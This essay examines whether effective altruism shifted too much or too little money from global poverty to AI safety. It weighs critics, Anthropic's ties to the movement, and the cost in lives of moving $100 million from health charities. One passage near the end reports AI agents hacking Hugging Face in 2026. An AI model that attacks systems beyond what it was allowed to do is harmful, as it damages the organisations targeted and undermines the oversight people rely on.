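Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, made the best-known early complaint after attending the movement's 2015 conference in Mountain View, California. He shared the movement's aims but thought it was turning from global poverty to computer science research aimed at preventing an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his explanation that the movement's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests" of its members. White men from the technology industry dominated the movement, and he thought they had convinced one another that their own field held the answer.

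Matthews also objected to putting probabilities on such beliefs, which he said gives "a false sense of statistical precision" (quoted in Scott Alexander's 2015 blog post *Stop Adding Zeroes*). He was right that nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion effect from a one-in-a-trillion effect. But donors who refuse to name a probability still imply one by how they divide their money. Someone who counts only people alive today and prefers bednets must believe that AI grants lower the risk by less than a certain amount, even if they never work out what it is.

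Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that members focused on AI were a minority. GiveWell and Giving What We Can, among others, still worked mainly on poverty. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money to education, development and renewable energy, had spoken at the conference just before the panel that alarmed Matthews. In another talk at the conference, published as *Why Global Poverty?*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) argued that members should put poverty first.

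In *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), Alexander offered a psychological explanation for the complaint, arguing that supporters of a dominant view tend to experience equal treatment of a rival as an attack on their own side. This may well describe some of the alarm in 2015. But supporters of a cause that really is losing its place will feel the same way, so the feeling isn't evidence for either side.

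Matthews was right about the direction of spending, but early. Four years later, AI still received only about 10 percent of the movement's money, compared with 44 percent for global health. By 2025, AI's share had reached about a third.

Other critics want donors to pay more attention to the harm AI does now. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates algorithmic discrimination, the working conditions of people who train AI, and the effects of data centres on nearby communities. They argue that longtermism and effective altruism attract "outsized resources", and cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety. That sum averaged $42 million a year over eight years and was about 12 percent of the funder's grants in that period, so it was hardly outsized within that budget. It may still have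 been outsized relative to spending on AI's present harms, which is the relevant comparison for their argument.

Müller and Spielkamp also argue that violations of rights can erode democracy, that a weakened democracy may be unable to coordinate, and that a society that can't coordinate may fail to deal with an existential threat. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, and that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. If they are right, some of the work they favour belongs in the existential-risk budget, and the mistake is more in how AI money is spent than in how much AI receives. Leaders in AI safety had moved some way towards this view by February 2026, when the work they most wanted to expand was on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

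Leif Wenar's Wired article *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* gives less support to the claim that AI got too much, because it criticizes the movement's poverty charities as well as its philosophy, and so gives donors no reason to move money from AI back to those charities. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, counts the article among two "mighty takedowns" that followed Bankman-Fried's sentencing, but also recommends a "rather sensible" criticism of it by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. A defender of the movement complains in *On Leif Wenar's absurdly unconvincing critique of effective altruism* that even if every claim in the article were true, it would show only that some of the movement's charities have assorted faults. That objection is too dismissive if the faults are serious.

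### Whether the movement helped build the AI industry

A more damaging charge is that the movement made the danger worse. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its IPO will bring the movement billions of dollars. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing AI systems, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that the movement's money and ideas were fuelling the race to build more powerful AI in the name of safety.

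There is good evidence that the movement supplied Anthropic with people. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many were effective altruists. Some of their former allies now regard the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety. Anthropic replies that, by showing that a careful company can also make money, it has created a "race to the top" in which rivals must compete on safety.

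The movement also supplied money. Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. But most of the movement's help to AI companies came through careers and investments, which don't count towards AI's share of giving. If donors had halved their grants to outside safety researchers, Anthropic's seven founders would still have left OpenAI to start a company. The charge that the movement sped up AI therefore applies to some of its career advice and a few of its grants, but much less to the rest of its AI giving. The charge also depends on how much later powerful AI would have arrived without these people, which nobody knows.

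Commentators on the flotation have mostly objected to the donors. The economist Scharpf (2026), who founded a business making affordable menstrual pads in Rwanda, argues in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that Silicon Valley uses effective altruism to make reckless ways of getting rich look virtuous, and that promises to give away billions don't excuse them. She adds that development economists were testing anti-poverty programmes with randomised trials years before effective altruism existed. The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) warns in *Effective Altruism’s big payday* that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that whatever benefits them also benefits the world. Anthropic's staff would find it convenient to believe that AI safety needs rich, powerful insiders, so they have good reason to seek outside advice.

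Neither argument helps much in deciding the right share for AI, because rich donors can improve their reputations just as well by funding bednets. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, even objects to how Dario Amodei once weighed an adult's death against an infant's when comparing two global health charities. By contrast, Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of the movement's giving to the poor, told Pollard that the same fortunes were a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty.

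### The complaint that AI got too little, too late

Supporters of the Singularity Institute were asking for substantial funding for AI risk before 2012. By 2019, the movement's leaders thought 30 percent of giving should go to AI, three times its actual share. Meeting that target would have taken about $125 million that year instead of $40 million. Berger has since conceded that Open Philanthropy was too slow to fund technical safety research in 2024.

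It is less clear that a larger budget would have helped. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers writes that when the team hires one person fewer, millions of dollars usually "just sit in an account for another year". The team often hires fewer people than it planned to. Under these conditions, assigning more of the budget to AI achieves little, while the same money could buy vaccines. The complaint is stronger if it is about hiring and training. If Open Philanthropy had recruited more grantmakers in 2019, it could have spent more on AI in 2024 without lowering its standards.

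Coefficient Giving's commitment of a billion dollars to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 revived the argument. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva called it a bad decision because he expected much higher returns over ten years from AI, biosecurity, American democracy, reproductive technology and new farming technology. Others replied that Coefficient Giving had far more than this to give, so the commitment might take little from those causes. One noted that Moskovitz had confirmed "surging budgets in 2026 across all categories". Dalva said he was much less opposed if there was no trade-off.

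The reply is convincing for 2026, when a shortage of staff limited AI grants more than a shortage of money did. It is weaker over a longer period, since a dollar spent on bednets this year can't pay for AI safety in 2029. Whether that matters depends on how much new money arrives and whether AI safety groups can use it. Coefficient Giving expects that a shortage of concrete, fundable plans could become a big problem in global health as well.

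*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, by someone who runs a fund for global health charities, argues instead that AI safety and global health are no longer simply rivals, because wealth from AI and expectations about AI's arrival now help set the budget for bednets. A crash in AI stocks could hurt both causes at once.

### The claim that little changed

Some defenders of the movement say that critics exaggerate the shift, because global health has always received more money than AI. That was clearly true through 2024 but may not have been in 2025, when AI received more than GiveWell granted. Whether global health still led that year depends on how much Coefficient Giving spent on its other health programmes. If Manifund's forecast for 2026 is right, AI safety will get nearly twice what GiveWell expects to grant, which weakens this defence.

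Gleiberman (2023) makes a version of the claim that is much more critical of the movement. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, she argues that AI and existential risk were central from the beginning and that the movement used global poverty to attract recruits and gain credibility. She spent four years reading the movement's online discussions without taking part, collected more than 12,000 documents, and based her analysis on 4,836 of them.

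Her evidence about the founders is strong. Toby Ord was working at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped create its first logo. In 2011 Nick Beckstead was writing about existential risk for his doctorate, and an extract won a competition at Bostrom's institute, but in the media he presented himself as focused on global poverty. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animals, and that the arguments about existential risk then often convinced them.

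Her conclusion about the movement as a whole goes further than this evidence supports. The founders' early interest in AI is compatible with a large later change in its funding. In 2011, members of Giving What We Can were still pledging to give to organisations that fought poverty in developing countries. Karnofsky, who later ran the movement's largest funder, decided against supporting the main AI charity in 2012, and in 2016 publicly explained why he had changed his mind. Gleiberman replies that effective altruism is essentially whatever its founders and leading organisations say it is. That definition makes ordinary members and donors nearly irrelevant, although they supplied much of the money and in 2017 still ranked poverty far above AI.

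Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* uses Gleiberman's research to make a harsher accusation, that leaders deliberately raised money and recruited people for poverty while caring about AI. A donor who gave to a malaria charity did pay for malaria prevention, so "switch" doesn't describe those gifts. The word fits recruitment better, because a student who joined to fight poverty might end up in a course weighted towards existential risk. Yet by late 2017 the main website's reading list covered several longtermist causes and left out poverty, which counts against the claim that leaders were hiding their interest in AI. Gleiberman dates more open support for AI as a cause to about 2016 or 2017, and doesn't question anyone's sincerity.

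Critics also disagree about this history. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) describes longtermism as an outgrowth of a movement that originally concentrated on poverty and factory farming. On her account the movement changed its priorities, whereas on Gleiberman's it mostly changed what it said in public. The two accounts fit together best if AI interested several founders early on but took most of a decade to affect how the movement spent its money.

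### What $100 million costs in lives

Any verdict on the shift depends partly on what the same money would have done elsewhere. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life through its 2022–2024 grants to four programmes at between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for bednets. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) gives a similar figure. It estimates that the $427 million directed in 2025 will save about 86,000 lives, or one for every $5,000. Some of that money went to programmes with other aims, so the grants meant to save lives cost somewhat less per life.

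These averages probably overstate the loss from moving $100 million to AI, because GiveWell would cancel its weakest grants first. In 2026 GiveWell lowered its bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, and estimated that this might allow about $90 million more in grants. Losing $100 million would roughly reverse that change and eliminate grants worth about 7 times the benchmark. If the average bednet grant had been worth 10 times the benchmark, saving a life with the cancelled grants would have cost about $7,900.

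| Basis for the estimate | Cost per life | Lives lost if $100 million moves |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements, 2022–2024 average | $3,500 | 28,600 |
| All GiveWell funding, 2025 | $5,000 | 20,100 |
| Bednets, 2022–2024 average | $5,500 | 18,200 |
| GiveWell's weakest grants, under the assumption above | $7,900 | 12,700 |

Coefficient Giving believes that the roughly $1 billion it had previously committed to GiveWell's recommendations saved over 100,000 lives, which suggests about 10,000 lives per $100 million. Moving $100 million from GiveWell's programmes to AI would therefore, on a reasonable estimate, lead to 10,000 to 20,000 more deaths, mostly of young children.

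If $100 million moved from health programmes to AI work, the health programmes would save 10,000 to 20,000 fewer lives. To save as many of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, the AI work would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1.25 to 2.5 in a million. If the risk is 10 percent, that means removing between one part in 80,000 and one part in 40,000 of it. That reduction is tiny, but nobody can check whether $100 million would achieve it. If the AI grants instead raised the risk by the same amount, the move would lead to 20,000 to 40,000 more deaths in expectation, half from the lost health funding and half from the added risk.

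The same range implies that the $168 million Coefficient Giving gave for AI in 2024 would have saved about 17,000 to 34,000 lives if all of it had gone to GiveWell's programmes. This is an upper limit on the number of lives not saved because of the shift. The actual number was probably lower, since some of the money would otherwise have gone to other causes or stayed invested.

### What donors could have known

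To match GiveWell's programmes at today's prices, the $40 million given to AI in 2019 had to remove one part in 100,000 to 200,000 of a 10 percent risk. People could easily believe or reject this, depending on whether they thought the field was at least slightly useful or was pursuing the wrong theories. AI's 10 percent share of giving was therefore defensible at the time, as 3 percent or 30 percent would have been. Critics who call it unreasonable need some evidence that the work was useless or harmful, because a lack of measurement alone doesn't favour any of these figures.

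The strongest case for an avoidable mistake is that AI risk got too little funding between 2012 and 2015. Karnofsky had good reasons to reject the Singularity Institute, but he could have started talking before 2013 to people who worked on AI. He would then have learned sooner that experts who had not commented on AI risk had no decisive objection to the subject. The field perhaps lost a few years of funding because of the delay, when it was still very small.

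### What progress by late 2026 vindicates

Coefficient Giving's leaders think events have supported them. Berger told Smith that the early bets on AI "have aged really well". Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes that people who took short timelines seriously are "looking increasingly correct", and cites AI agents that write software and the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue.

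They are right about the forecasts. A donor who dismissed powerful AI in 2016 as a problem for the next century made a bad prediction, as did one who expected AI systems to remain passive tools. Some of the predicted misbehaviour has also happened. When AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger says this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Having such a group ready was useful, and an early funder deserves credit for that.

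Correct forecasts don't show that the grants made a catastrophe less likely. The value of an early grant depends on the chance that powerful AI arrives in time for the work to matter, multiplied by the amount of risk the work removes if it does. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. Suppose a $100 million programme would have reduced the risk by 20 in a million if AI arrived in that period, and not at all otherwise. At a 10 percent chance, its expected effect was a reduction of 2 in a million, roughly equal in value to GiveWell's programmes. If we then learn that AI will almost certainly arrive in time, the figure rises to nearly 20 in a million. But if the programme wouldn't have reduced the risk even then, its value is still zero.

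Fast progress therefore makes useful early work look up to ten times better than it did in 2016, but doesn't show whether the work was useful. Redwood's analysis of the breach is some evidence that it was, although investigating an incident is much easier than preventing a takeover. The median respondent at the February 2026 meeting on existential security still put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power this century at 25 percent. That figure doesn't show that a decade of grants failed, because it might have been slightly or much higher without them.

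The early donors also can't take all the progress in AI as independent confirmation of their views, because people from their community founded Anthropic and built some of the most capable systems. Those people may have helped make the community's forecasts come true by speeding up AI.

The earlier spending on global health looks better in hindsight than people in this debate often suggest. Children who would have died of malaria in 2016 are alive, and no development in AI since then makes those grants a mistake. The case for having given more to reduce AI risk depends on what the extra money might have prevented, and the worst of that danger, if it exists, is still to come.

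### Whether a few people should have decided

Zoe Cremer (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, recalls that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions became exhausting. By 2021 she and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, believed that many of the field's methods made no sense. They wrote a paper, "Democratising Risk", to make room for other approaches in a field that was "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". Their criticism is about how the movement chose its priorities, so it would hold even if all the money should go to AI.

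Much of the evidence supports the critics. One couple supplied most of the money, leaders admitted deferring to the couple's advisers, and the Centre for Effective Altruism repeatedly underrepresented causes its staff didn't favour. A researcher who depends on a funder has a reason to keep quiet about the funder's mistakes, and the funder then hears more agreement than exists.

It is less clear that a fairer process within the movement would have produced a very different share. In the winter of 2023–24, ordinary members wanted AI to get 23 percent of resources. In 2024, Coefficient Giving's AI grants were 18 percent of the roughly $950 million that it and GiveWell granted in total, after subtracting $100 million probably counted by both. Including other AI donors would raise that share, perhaps to about what members wanted. This comparison favors the movement, because the same leaders and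 courses had shaped many members' opinions. A wider public vote, closer to the spirit of Cremer and Kemp's title, might have given AI far less in 2019 and far more now.

The objection to concentrated power applies equally to decisions that favour the poor. The same small group that raised AI's budget also chose to give $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* says the money will probably do an enormous amount of good but makes the concentration of power worse. Critics who object to a few donors having this power only when the money goes to AI are objecting to AI spending, and should defend that objection directly.

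### Whether the money went to the right grants

Even if a third of the budget is the right share, some of that money can go to poor projects. Open Philanthropy was disappointed by some of its earlier technical grants, and it later judged that its help with Wytham Abbey would not have met its higher standard. Its grant to OpenAI is harder to judge, because it may have bought some influence over safety at an important company or merely helped that company grow.

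Coefficient Giving calls its rising grant totals a proxy for the number of good opportunities it is finding. They are a weak proxy, because they would also rise if a funder lowered its standards. Useful evidence would include whether AI companies adopted a grantee's methods, whether outside experts found its research sound, and whether a law it promoted changed what companies did. These results wouldn't show how many lives were saved, but they could distinguish a productive group from one that mainly hires people and publishes papers.

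Bad grants don't always justify a smaller budget. If better AI projects are available, the funder should switch to those. If the bad grants were the best on offer, it should move money out of AI until the field improves. The recent growth makes this distinction urgent, because Coefficient Giving made most of its largest catastrophic-risk grants in 2026 and has reduced the review they receive. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. This saves time, which is valuable when timelines are short, but it leaves fewer people to notice that a project would speed up the technology it is supposed to make safe.
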